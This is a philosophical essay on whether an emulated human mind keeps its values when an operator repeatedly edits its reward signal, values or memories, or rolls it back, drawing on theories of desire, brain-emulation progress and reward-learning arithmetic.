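# Value continuity in a digitised mind whose reward system is repeatedly reset by someone else

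## What is being asked, and what exactly would be reset?

Value continuity means that a person keeps caring about the same things over time and through changes to their mind. Most people's values shift slowly, through experience, argument, illness and age, and nobody else controls the process. But if a person's brain ran as software, whoever controlled the computer could repeatedly alter that person's values, memories or reward system (the circuits that mark what happens as good or bad and shape later motivation accordingly).

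An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. The operator is the outside person or organisation that controls the emulation and makes the changes. A value is something a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, though philosophers disagree about what that means. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so nobody has observed such a reset. The nearest evidence comes from patients whose reward circuits have been altered by disease, drugs or implanted electrodes. This is evidence by analogy, because those patients have living brains, which doctors cannot restore from a saved copy.

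### Three questions about one teacher

Mara is a teacher whose body died some years ago. A company, the operator, now runs an emulation of her brain, which teaches fractions to children through a screen. She values teaching. She enjoys it most days, plans her weeks around it, and even on a bad afternoon would say it was worth doing and give reasons. Suppose that on Sunday night the operator changes something in her.

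On Monday one can ask whether Mara's values are still there, whether Mara is still there, and whether the teacher in front of the class is still an agent, meaning someone whose actions are her own. These questions can have different answers, but people treat them as one because the answers mostly agree in everyday life.

Values can outlast the person who held them. If the operator copied Mara's devotion to teaching into someone else's emulation and then deleted Mara, the devotion would survive without her. People also commonly lose a value and remain the same person, as when a teacher loses interest at fifty and starts selling houses.

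Agency is harder to attribute. Suppose Mara has begun to doubt whether teaching suits her, and the operator removes the doubt every night. Her values now persist better than most people's, and there is no obvious reason to think she dies in the night. But it is still unclear whether her arrival in class on Monday is her doing or the operator's, and evidence that she loves teaching as much as ever would not settle that.

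### What an emulation is, and why an operator could edit one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a system that matches its target's outputs, given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the trace of the memory or report that there was none.

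An operator who wanted a diary-trained imitation of Mara to stop praising teaching would only have to change what it writes. In an emulation of her, the operator could also change the circuits that make her care about teaching.

The circuits must also be hers. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation proposes that one test of an upload is whether it carries an individual's memories or synaptic weights. A synapse is a junction between neurons, and its weight is how strongly one neuron affects the next. A model that fails this test is generic. A generic model of a teacher's brain might value teaching too, but it would not contain Mara's values for anyone to preserve or destroy.

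A living brain stores what it has learned in its tissue. Drugs and electrodes can affect that tissue, but nobody can read all of it, rewrite a chosen part or copy it. An emulation's state is a very large set of numbers in a computer's memory. Anyone who can read the numbers can save them to a disk, and anyone who can write them can change some and leave the rest. Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), describes the goal as a software model of a mind that can be stored and later moved to new hardware.

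Editing a mind takes more understanding than copying it, though. Mandelbaum explains that advocates of emulation hope to reproduce a brain from its parts and their interactions without understanding how the whole produces thought. If that worked, an operator could easily save and restore Mara from the first day without knowing what any of the numbers mean. Changing only her love of teaching would take a great deal of knowledge. Changing her reward system would probably fall in between, because an operator who had located the circuits behind the reward signal could alter their response without understanding the rest of her.

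### How far brain emulation has come by late 2026

*A connectomics milestone* (Google Research, 2026) presents the largest brain map so far, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Google Research and the HHMI Janelia research campus published the map in September 2026, and within days people online had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), "We have not uploaded flies." The map is a connectome, a wiring diagram that records how many synapses run from each neuron to each other neuron. It does not record how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or how each cell behaves electrically, so modellers guess or fit those values. Mineault notes that in the simplest working model of the fly brain, every neuron has the same settings and a single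 constant scales every connection.

In March 2026, Eon Systems made a more ambitious attempt, connecting a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which then walked towards food, stopped to groom and ate. The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the walking and grooming came from routines already programmed into the body, with the brain model acting as a switch. Eon Systems acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that internal state, plasticity (the capacity of connections to change) and learning are largely missing. For Mara's case, that gap matters more than the preprogrammed walking. An operator could make this fly ignore sugar by cutting a connection, but could not change what it finds rewarding and wait for its habits to follow, because the fly forms no habits.

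Zanichelli and colleagues find the same gap in most models, which still omit neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. Mandelbaum points out that a wiring diagram does not contain these chemicals, although in the roundworm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse, and that doctors use these substances to change a patient's motivation. He adds that an upload with no motivation would not do anything. The online companion to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists the requirements for a minimal brain emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of synapses, varied cell types and timing as fast as neuronal firing. The list does not include learning, so Mara, who has a reward system and learns from it, would have to be much more than a minimal emulation.

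Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), the team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of one particular mouse. It also lacks the centre of the reward system, because the cells that supply most of the brain's dopamine are in the midbrain, below the cortex.

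Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest volume of human brain mapped down to the synapse at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 is meant to produce a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that the team will train on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The result would be a simulation that doesn't represent any particular person.

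Researchers cited in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades. Mapping a brain in enough detail for this means slicing it up after death, so anyone hoping to be emulated would first need a well-preserved brain. Costandi's *Afterlife* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 300 American physicians gave a median probability of 25.5 per cent that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough neural information for a future revival. Their estimate is weak evidence about whether anyone will learn to read that information back.

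We will assume, then, that the engineering works and, for argument's sake, that Mara is conscious. The main reason to doubt the second assumption is the biological theory of consciousness, according to which experience depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of neurons. If that is right, software could reproduce everything the machinery does and feel nothing. Mandelbaum does not endorse the theory, but he counts it among the few viable accounts of consciousness, and if it is true, there may be nobody for a reset to harm.

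### The four operations

Two quantities help distinguish the operations. The reward signal, r, is the reward system's momentary output, such as how good a lesson is as it happens. The learned estimate, V, is the stored expectation of reward from an activity. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, call V the value function. That name is misleading here because V is a forecast of reward, and a person can value something she doesn't expect to enjoy. Suppose that for years a good lesson has given Mara r = 1, and her V for teaching has settled at 1.

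A *reward edit* changes what the reward system marks as good or bad. The operator might set Mara's signal for a good lesson to r = 0. At that moment V is still 1, and her memories, beliefs and considered view of teaching are unchanged. If the operator did nothing else on Sunday night, she would go to class on Monday as keen as ever, but the lesson would not feel rewarding. Whether the lower signal would then reduce her motivation, and in time change her values, depends on how the reward system trains the rest of her.

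A *value edit* skips the training and changes the stored desires or values directly. A desire, in this sense, is any state that moves a person towards something, whether or not she approves of it. The operator might give Mara a craving she dislikes having, or replace her conviction that teaching matters with a conviction that sales figures do. In the second case she would wake on Monday with no wish to teach. Her reward system would be unchanged, so if someone persuaded her to give a lesson, she might be surprised to enjoy it. She would also remember caring about her pupils for thirty years, and might find it hard to explain why she had.

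In a *memory erasure*, the operator removes chosen memories and keeps the rest of the mind. Suppose Mara loses her first year in the classroom, including her memory of a boy who learned to subtract. If the operator can remove only those memories, then r and V don't change, and neither does her conviction that teaching matters. She still wants to teach, but she can no longer fully explain why, which could make the value harder to defend if someone later challenged it.

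A *rollback* replaces the current state of the whole mind with an earlier saved state. Mara loses everything she has learned, felt or decided since the save, including any thought she was in the middle of. If the save is a month old, her pupils will be a month further on than she remembers. An employer might want to keep a copy from a worker's most willing day and roll the worker back to it.

How much of the file an operation changes is a poor guide to its effect on Mara's values. A rollback to last week replaces every number in the file but may leave her love of teaching exactly as it was. The reward edit in the example changes one setting and leaves her values unchanged that night, but it could gradually erode them by the summer.

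An operator could also combine operations. If the operator edited Mara's values and then erased any memory that conflicted with the edit, she would have a new ambition and could not tell by introspection that she had ever had another. A rollback could reverse an edit, or remove her knowledge that one had occurred.

Repeated reward edits and repeated rollbacks have different effects. Each reward edit acts on a mind already shaped by earlier ones, so a long series can change Mara's values greatly even if no single edit looks large. Such accumulated change is value drift, whatever its cause. Repeated rollbacks to one saved state cause no drift because each returns Mara to the same state, but each also erases what she has experienced since she was last in that state.

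### The same Mara, or one exactly like her

People use "the same" in two senses. Two neighbours who drive the same car may share one vehicle, or each may own a car of the same model. The first sense is numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. In the second sense, the cars are only similar, however exactly they match. Unlike similarity, numerical identity does not come in degrees, on the usual view.

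The distinction seldom causes trouble with ordinary people, because nobody meets an exact duplicate, but the operator could make one of Mara in minutes. Suppose it loads Sunday's saved state onto two machines. Two teachers wake up with the same memories and the same plans for Monday, and each sincerely says that she is Mara. They are separate individuals, since the operator could switch one off while the other went on teaching. But if each were numerically identical to Sunday's Mara, they would have to be identical to each other. So at least one of them is not Sunday's Mara, even though both match her exactly in values, memories and character. A few philosophers would instead say that two people had been there all along. Either way, such a match is not enough to show that the same individual has survived.

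Mandelbaum takes the issues in the same order, asking first whether copying a brain's wiring would reproduce a person's psychology and then, if so, whether the copy would be that person. The Carboncopies Foundation's test about individual memories addresses the first question. It would distinguish an emulation of Mara from a generic teacher, and both duplicates would pass it.

A large difference between someone's earlier and later selves also doesn't show that the earlier person no longer exists. Mara at fifty had little in common with Mara at eight, yet nobody concludes that the child died. An operator who rewrites her love of teaching has made her less like her former self, but it takes a further argument to show that the result is a different person.

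To assess the resets, we compare the emulation before an operation with the emulation after it. This comparison does not depend on the older puzzle of whether the emulation is the same person as the woman whose brain was scanned. Someone who thinks the scan produced only a replica can date Mara's life from when the program first ran.

The distinction applies more directly to rollback than to the other three operations. An edit or an erasure alters a mind that can keep running. In a rollback, the operator discards the Mara who had been running and starts a mind from a file, just as it did with the two duplicates.

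## What counts as a value, and is it part of the reward system?

After Sunday's reward edit, Mara's r for a good lesson is 0 and her V is still 1. Whether she has already lost a value depends on what a value is. If valuing teaching means having a reward system that treats lessons as good, she lost that value on Sunday night. If it means endorsing teaching when she thinks about it, the operator has not changed it yet.

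We can't decide between these from her behaviour on Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the most widely held theory of desire: to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recalls Warren Quinn's counterexample of a man who switches on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, so he has the disposition without seeming to want the radios on. People can also act against what they want. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which children get the treats on the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and receive two, although they understand the rule. Judging by their choices alone, we would conclude that they preferred fewer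 treats.

### Desire as a state of the reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder drew a theory of desire from neuroscience. He looked for what in the brain causes all the effects that people associate with desire, such as acting, feeling pleasure and paying attention. He identified the reward system as the cause and argued that its essential function is to drive a kind of learning. Arpaly and Schroeder built a moral psychology on this theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They treat intrinsic desires, or desires for something for its own sake, as brain states that commonly but not necessarily cause impulses to act.

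For Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward. "Reward" here means whatever triggers reinforcement learning, such as the good response to a shy pupil's remarks that leads the pupil to speak more in class. According to Pober, the reward system continuously calculates the reward received, r, and the reward expected, V. The difference, r − V, is the learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder associate desire with r. People keep their desires while asleep, so a desire can't be a single burst of the signal. Schroeder identifies it with a lasting arrangement in the brain through which a representation of the desired thing contributes to the signal whenever that representation occurs.

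If this is right, the reward edit on Sunday night removed Mara's desire to teach, and her keenness on Monday would mislead her about what she wanted. But much depends on which responses the operator edits. Perhaps what Mara wants for its own sake is for children to understand things, and she wants to give a good lesson because it is an instance of that. Arpaly and Schroeder call this second desire a realizer desire. An operator who silenced her response to lessons but not her response to a child's understanding would have left her intrinsic desire intact.

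Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but groups them with expected reward, V. One of his examples is Homer, who remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. He buys one, feels his mouth water, and finds it much too sweet. Most people would say that Homer wanted the bar and was disappointed. On the original theory, either he had not wanted it since childhood, or he had wanted a taste he wrongly expected it to have.

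Pober's main argument is about timing. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992) trained monkeys to press a lever for apple juice when a light blinked. In early trials, the monkeys' dopamine system produced a burst of activity when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, the burst came with the light instead of the juice. Pober infers that whatever moves an animal to get something must be active before the animal has it, and only the expectation is active then. On this view, Mara still desires to teach on Monday morning, because V is still 1.

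Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it, arguing that expectations are predictions, which are true or false, while desires are neither. Pober replies that a prediction and a desire can have the same content but differ in what a person ought to do with them. Someone who predicted sun and wakes to rain should drop the prediction, but someone who wanted sun has no such reason to stop wanting it.

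The reply seems to meet their objection, and the timing argument is persuasive about what gets Mara to class. But Arpaly and Schroeder can accept that V gets her there and deny that V is her desire, because they already make a similar distinction about addiction. An addictive drug pushes the expected reward far above the reward received. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the excess pull as something added to the addict's desire, and blame the addict less for acting on it, whereas Pober counts all of the pull as desire. After the edit, Mara resembles the addict because her expected reward is 1 and her actual reward is 0. So on the original theory, her Monday enthusiasm is not a desire.

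Critics object that neither version describes what people mean by desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Schroeder's theory, a creature could desire sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to do anything about them. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, a category whose nature scientists have to discover, as chemists discovered what water is. That nature may not include the features people associate with desire.

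The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *In Praise of Desire* raises a different objection that is harder to answer that way. Arpaly and Schroeder cite people with Parkinson's disease, who lose the motivation to act as their dopamine system fails. The reviewer responds that this may show only that desires need the system to produce action. Some desires could still originate outside it, in judgements about what would be best. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that such judgements have no influence unless the person also desires to follow them, and the reviewer admits that the neuroscience is too unsettled to decide the point. If the reviewer is right and Mara's wish to teach comes from a judgement, editing r would not directly remove it.

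### Wanting and liking

Both versions of the theory treat the reward system as one mechanism, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides what people loosely call reward into two processes, liking and wanting. In the passage Sotala quotes, liking corresponds to palatability, and wanting to appetite or craving. They usually go together, but an intervention can suppress either one and leave the other. Rats without a working dopamine system still take pleasure in tastes, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, rats genetically engineered to lack one starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. Addicts show the opposite pattern, since they can want a drug intensely while getting little or no pleasure from it.

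An operator who wanted to make lessons unrewarding would therefore have to choose what to change. If the operator suppressed only liking, Mara would go to class eagerly but not enjoy the lesson. If the operator suppressed only wanting, she would enjoy the lesson once someone had put her in front of the children, but she might never go on her own. The operator could also leave both alone and block the learning signal, and she would notice nothing on Monday. Setting r to 0, as in the example of Sunday's edit, is shorthand for some mixture of these changes.

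The biology may not allow a clean choice. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Three Faces of Desire* notes that dopamine signals also reflect novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain. An operator who turned the dopamine down would change much more than Mara's response to teaching. Pober adds that Berridge himself does not think these circuits compute expected and received reward, so the neuroscience behind both reward theories is disputed.

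Wanting can also change without new experience of reward. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when researchers deprived them of salt, they began to want it before they had tasted it in that state. Their brains had evidently recalculated how much to want salt based on what the body lacked, rather than just using a stored value. An operator might similarly be able to change what Mara wants by altering a signal such as hunger or fatigue, while leaving both r and V for teaching unchanged.

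Sotala was looking for a definition of human values that a machine could learn. He suggests that values are concepts covering situations that have brought a person reward, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake because the concepts carry good feeling. He ties values mainly to liking rather than wanting, since wanting something without liking it looks more like a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. His account fits Mara on most days, but less well on the bad afternoons when she still thinks the work is worth doing.

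### Standing by what one wants

Another group of philosophers looks for values in people's attitudes to their own desires, and defining a value by what a person would stand by on reflection already favours their view. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, imagines two drug addicts who always give in. One hates the craving, fights it, and wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last wish a second-order volition. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without ever considering which desire he wants to be moved by. Both have the same physiological condition, so even a complete description of their cravings would leave out the difference between them.

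Frankfurt's later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), extend the idea over time. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it, to feel it as a lapse if the desire weakens, and to be ready to refresh it. A man may want to flick away a crumb without caring about it in this sense, since he would not mind if the desire disappeared. Mara still cares about teaching, because the reward edit has changed how lessons feel but has not yet changed what she wants to keep wanting. If she learned of the edit on Monday, she would presumably ask the operator to undo it, and if the operator refused, she might look for ways to keep her enthusiasm up.

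David Lewis's shorter formula in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) is that to value something is to desire to desire it. In his example, a thoughtful addict desires the drug but desires not to desire it, so he doesn't value it. The second-order desire has to be intrinsic, so someone who wants to want to exercise only in order to lose weight doesn't value exercise. It is unclear how often people have second-order desires that pass this test, since most seem to be means to something else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Mara wants to keep wanting to teach mainly because the alternative is being switched off, she doesn't value teaching by Lewis's definition.

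Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, found a gap in Frankfurt's original account. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and the same could happen at every higher level. Frankfurt had replied that a decisive commitment to a desire settles the question, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. The philosopher Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later papers focus on whether someone identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. In the 2005 lectures, that means accepting the desire willingly, with no conflict at any level, which avoids the infinite regress. It also makes the test easier to pass, because Frankfurt requires only acceptance, even if weary, and disregards where the desire came from. Whether a value installed by an operator can become someone's own in this way is a question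 about agency.

Watson instead defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, give as her idea of a good and defensible life. They belong to her valuational system, the considerations she uses to judge what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of whatever actually moves her. A squash player who is losing badly, for example, may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face while seeing nothing to be said for doing it. The two systems overlap, and a person is free to the extent that her judgements determine what she does. On this account, the reward edit leaves Mara's value in place on Sunday night, because she still judges that teaching is worthwhile.

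Two remarks in Watson's paper qualify that verdict. He says that people value some activities, such as eating, partly because they have an appetite for them, and would think it a real loss if the appetite went and tasteless capsules nourished them instead. Mara may likewise value teaching partly because she delights in a good lesson. If so, by removing that delight, the edit has already taken away something she values. Watson also says that if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value, that would count against its being her value. So if the edit eventually left Mara with no inclination to teach, she could not keep the value just by continuing to praise the profession.

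*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes the main objection to Watson, that he moves the regress from desires to values. A person can ask why her principles deserve authority over her appetites, just as she can ask this of a second-order desire, and Watson gives no criteria for answering. His paper contains a partial reply, that a person can reject one set of principles only from the standpoint of another, and if she rejected all of them she would have no standpoint left. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere, but it does not show that it stops in the right place. That is a practical difficulty for Mara, because an operator who rewrote her principles would also rewrite the standpoint from which she would criticise them.

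A case from *In Praise of Desire* counts against all of the endorsement accounts. Huckleberry Finn protects Jim from the slave-catchers while believing that Jim is his owner's rightful property. Arpaly and Schroeder credit Huck with an intrinsic desire that everyone be treated with respect, although this desire conflicts with his moral convictions. If he values Jim's freedom at all, he does so without endorsing that value. A defender could answer that Huck would endorse the desire if he thought longer, but this defines his values by what he would endorse rather than what he endorses now, and the defender must then specify which conditions of reflection count.

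The endorsement accounts may also depend on the reward system more than they appear to. If Frankfurt and Lewis are right about which desires matter, and Schroeder is right about what a desire is made of, then Mara's desire to keep wanting to teach is itself a state of her reward system. The operator could remove it with a reward edit that targets her attitude to teaching rather than the lessons. This is less of a problem for Watson's account, because he treats judgement as a source of motivation in its own right. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* left open a similar possibility.

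### Values as standing policies

In papers collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Michael Bratman connects valuing with planning. People can't deliberate afresh at every moment, so they settle some matters in advance by forming intentions. A policy is an intention for a recurring kind of situation, such as always wearing a seat belt when driving. On this view, valuing teaching is roughly a policy of treating teaching as a reason when deciding what to do. If someone offers Mara a better-paid job, she follows this policy by weighing the effect on her pupils, whether or not she feels warmly towards them that day.

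Having a policy can involve more than judging what is good. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student could judge both courses worthy and still have to commit to one. Mara may likewise think nursing is as valuable as teaching without having built her life around it.

Why should a policy have more authority than any other attitude? A man may have a policy of never admitting a mistake and wish that he didn't. Bratman answers that policies connect what a person decided last year with what she does today and intends for next term, and that such connections are part of what makes hers one continuing life. A policy has authority if it connects her life in this way and no other policy of hers opposes it. If the man's wish to admit mistakes has itself become a policy, the old policy loses its authority.

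Mara's policies would survive Sunday night because policies do not depend on the next reward. But she could still reconsider them, and a term of joyless lessons is an ordinary reason to reconsider a career. The changed signal would lower V and so weaken the motivation she brings to that decision. How quickly this would happen depends on how the brain relearns its estimates.

### Reward as evidence

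The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed that reward is evidence about a person's values and does not constitute them. A person learns what she values from her reward signals much as she learns about her surroundings from her senses. Evidence can mislead, and someone who knows why it is misleading can discount it. A man who feels wonderful on heroin need not conclude that he has discovered a new value. If Mara knew about the edit, she could attribute Monday's flat lesson to a faulty reward signal. Otherwise, she might wrongly decide that she had never cared much for teaching.

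This explains why people distrust pleasure that a drug produces, which is harder to explain on the reward theory of desire. But it is difficult to say what the evidence is about. A chair exists whether or not anyone sees it, but nobody can inspect Mara's values independently of her reward signals, beliefs and behaviour. If her values persist after the operator has rewritten the signal, something other than the signal must be holding them.

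Defenders of the view answer with an analogy from software. Suppose a messaging company keeps its users' messages in a main database, with a copy in a faster, temporary store. If someone wipes the database, the company can restore it from the copy, but in ordinary operation the database is still the authoritative record. Similarly, a person whose reward signals all fell to zero would still have her learned estimates, her beliefs about what she values and her friends' memories of what she was like. Although these all came from reward originally, she could use them to restore the old signals.

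The answer works for a single accident, but it concedes a lot by treating the signal as the authoritative record of someone's values, which makes it more than evidence about them. It also relies on the accident being rare. If an operator rewrites Mara's reward signal every month, there is no ordinary operation to appeal to, and the view doesn't make clear whether the current signal or the older estimates should count as the record of what she values.

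The reward edit in the table is Sunday's edit. The value edit substitutes sales-figure equivalents for four things: Mara's conviction that teaching matters, her policy of treating it as a reason, her wish to teach, and the estimate V behind that wish. It leaves r for a good lesson at 1.

| Account of desire or value | Mara immediately after the reward edit | Mara immediately after the value edit |
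|---|---|---|
| Desire as reward received | No longer desires to teach, though she feels keen | Still desires to teach, without knowing it |
| Desire as reward expected | Still desires to teach | No longer desires to teach |
| Caring, or desiring to desire | Still values teaching and would want her enthusiasm restored | Values sales figures |
| Judgement of what is worthwhile | Still values teaching, but may have lost an enjoyment she also valued | Values sales figures |
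| Standing policy | Still values teaching | Values sales figures, though last week's plans still concern her pupils |
| Reward as evidence | Still values teaching, but her next lesson will mislead her about it | Is probably mistaken about her values, and a good lesson would be evidence of the mistake |

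## How does a changed reward signal alter values already learned?

Mara expects her first lesson after the reward edit to feel as good as usual, but it doesn't. On most theories of reward learning, this mismatch starts to change V, her learned estimate. Whether V is one of her values depends on which account of values is right. But V supplies much of her enthusiasm for teaching, and a person who has lost all enthusiasm for something may in time stop standing by it.

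### The update rule

Researchers call the learning signal, r − V, the prediction error. The idea that such errors drive learning owes much to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s. Kamin first taught rats that a cue announced an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although it also came just before the outcome every time. They could already predict the outcome from the first cue, so it did not surprise them. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how this effect, known as blocking, led Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner to a formula for learning in 1972. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the formula to cover delayed rewards.

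For a single activity such as teaching, the simplest version of the rule is:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Sunday's edit set r to 0. Under the rule, that would bring V down towards 0 and leave Mara indifferent to teaching. Suppose the operator goes further and makes lessons unpleasant. On a scale where a good lesson used to give her 10, her V is 10, the operator sets r to −5, and α is 0.1. In the first lesson the prediction error is −15, so V falls by 1.5 to 8.5. In the second the error is −13.5, and V falls to 7.15. Each lesson removes a tenth of the remaining gap between V and −5. The gap starts at 15, so after n lessons it is 15 × 0.9^n, and

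V = −5 + 15 × 0.9^n

| Lessons taught | Mara's V for teaching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 11 | −0.3 |
| 20 | −3.2 |

V turns negative at the eleventh lesson. If Mara teaches once every weekday, then on the Monday of the third week she starts to expect to dislike teaching.

That date depends heavily on α, whose value is a guess. The sign would take 110 lessons to change with α at 0.01, and two with α at 0.5. An operator with enough control over the emulation might be able to set α as well.

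Mara's decades of good lessons give her little protection against a changed reward signal. If her brain simply averaged every lesson she had ever taught, then after a thousand lessons at 10, the average would stay positive until she had taught two thousand at −5. With a constant α, however, each new lesson shrinks the influence of every old one by a tenth. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* explains that designers often accept this because the estimate can keep up when whatever produces the rewards changes, even though it never settles on the true average if rewards vary. The same adaptability lets an operator redirect the learner fairly quickly.

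If Mara never teaches, there is no r to compare with V, so V stays at 10. She could spend years looking forward to an activity that would now make her miserable. She could also protect her enthusiasm by staying out of the classroom.

### When the operator keeps changing the reward

Now suppose the operator switches the reward between −5 and 10 every ten lessons. Mara's V falls from 10 to 0.2 in the first block, recovers to 6.6, drops to −1.0, and recovers to 6.2. It then settles into swinging between about 6.1 and −1.1.

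The same arithmetic gives the limits of the swing. Ten lessons leave 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of the gap at the start of the block. If H is the top of the settled swing and L the bottom, then L + 5 = 0.35(H + 5) and 10 − H = 0.35(10 − L). Solving these equations gives the figures above, with a midpoint of 2.5, halfway between the two rewards.

The operator can restore the original reward every time without ever restoring Mara's original estimate, because ten good lessons are too few to bring V back to 10. Faster switching would make V vary even less. If the reward changed after every lesson, V would end up moving between about 2.1 and 2.9, and she would be permanently lukewarm.

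All this assumes that Mara teaches regardless of what she expects. Suppose instead that she goes to class only while V is positive. On the ten-lesson schedule, V first drops below zero after the twenty-eighth lesson, and she stops. The operator could then set the reward back to 10 permanently, and she would never find out. A single lesson would raise V to about 1 and start her teaching again, but someone else would have to persuade her to give it. The effect of the resets therefore depends on what Mara does between them, as well as on the settings the operator chooses.

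### How closely do brains follow the rule?

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from dopamine. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the activity of 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys resembled a prediction error. As in Schultz's earlier experiment with the light and the juice, these neurons responded to surprising rewards but not to predicted ones. They also fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

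Some researchers have also done roughly what the operator does, by switching dopamine neurons on from outside. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate these neurons in rats, which made the rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019), stimulation can also prevent extinction, the fading of a learned response after its reward stops. In one experiment, monkeys saw two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus stimulation, and came to prefer the second within 20 to 25 repetitions. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reports that some mice keep pressing a lever that stimulates their dopamine neurons even when it also shocks their feet.

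This is good evidence that someone who controls the signal can change what an animal seeks, but weaker evidence that the change happens through the rule. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which. If the stimulation had worked as a plain reward error, the rats should have come to value the cues that came before it. They did not, although they did learn what the cues led to. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably between paradigms and that researchers will either greatly improve the reward-error theory or abandon it.

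Another difficulty with the example of repeated resets is that a learned response can disappear while the learning behind it remains. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that either of two tones might bring sugar water. One group then heard the first tone repeatedly without getting sugar, until they stopped licking in anticipation. When the sugar returned, the mice started licking in anticipation again within a few trials, much faster than they had first learned to. The simple rule doesn't account for this, because it implies that their V for that tone had gone back to zero and would have to climb again from there.

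A second group also stopped getting sugar after the first tone, but kept getting it after the other tone. These mice relearned the first tone as slowly as if it were new, and 40 per cent of them never relearned it. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the brain stores a record of what tends to come before a reward and revises it only when a reward arrives, so the record stays the same in mice that get no sugar. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the second group's training no longer erased the memory.

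If people learn in the same way, an operator who only removed the reward from Mara's lessons would suppress her interest but leave the attachment in place, and her interest could return within a few good lessons. Later recoveries would be quicker than calculated. To remove the attachment, the operator would have to keep giving her the same kind of reward when she had not been teaching. This is a large extrapolation from mice and sugar, especially since these mice only lost a reward, whereas the operator has made lessons unpleasant.

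### Byrnes's demon

A single number cannot represent Mara's understanding of what a lesson is or her ability to plan one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, includes this kind of understanding in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines an agent with desires and a model of the world, and a demon that can edit those desires from inside the agent's head. The agent does all the thinking, while the demon sees only how much the agent desired what is now happening and how much reward it brings. If the agent had 10 points of desire for something and the reward is −5, the demon edits the desire to reduce the discrepancy. Mara's figures come from this example.

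Byrnes mainly argues that such an agent is usually not trying to get reward. Mara, for example, plans her lessons so that children will understand fractions. She finds out how her reward system responds to a lesson only by giving it. The reward signal then changes what she will want next time, so an operator can redirect her even if she has never cared about the signal.

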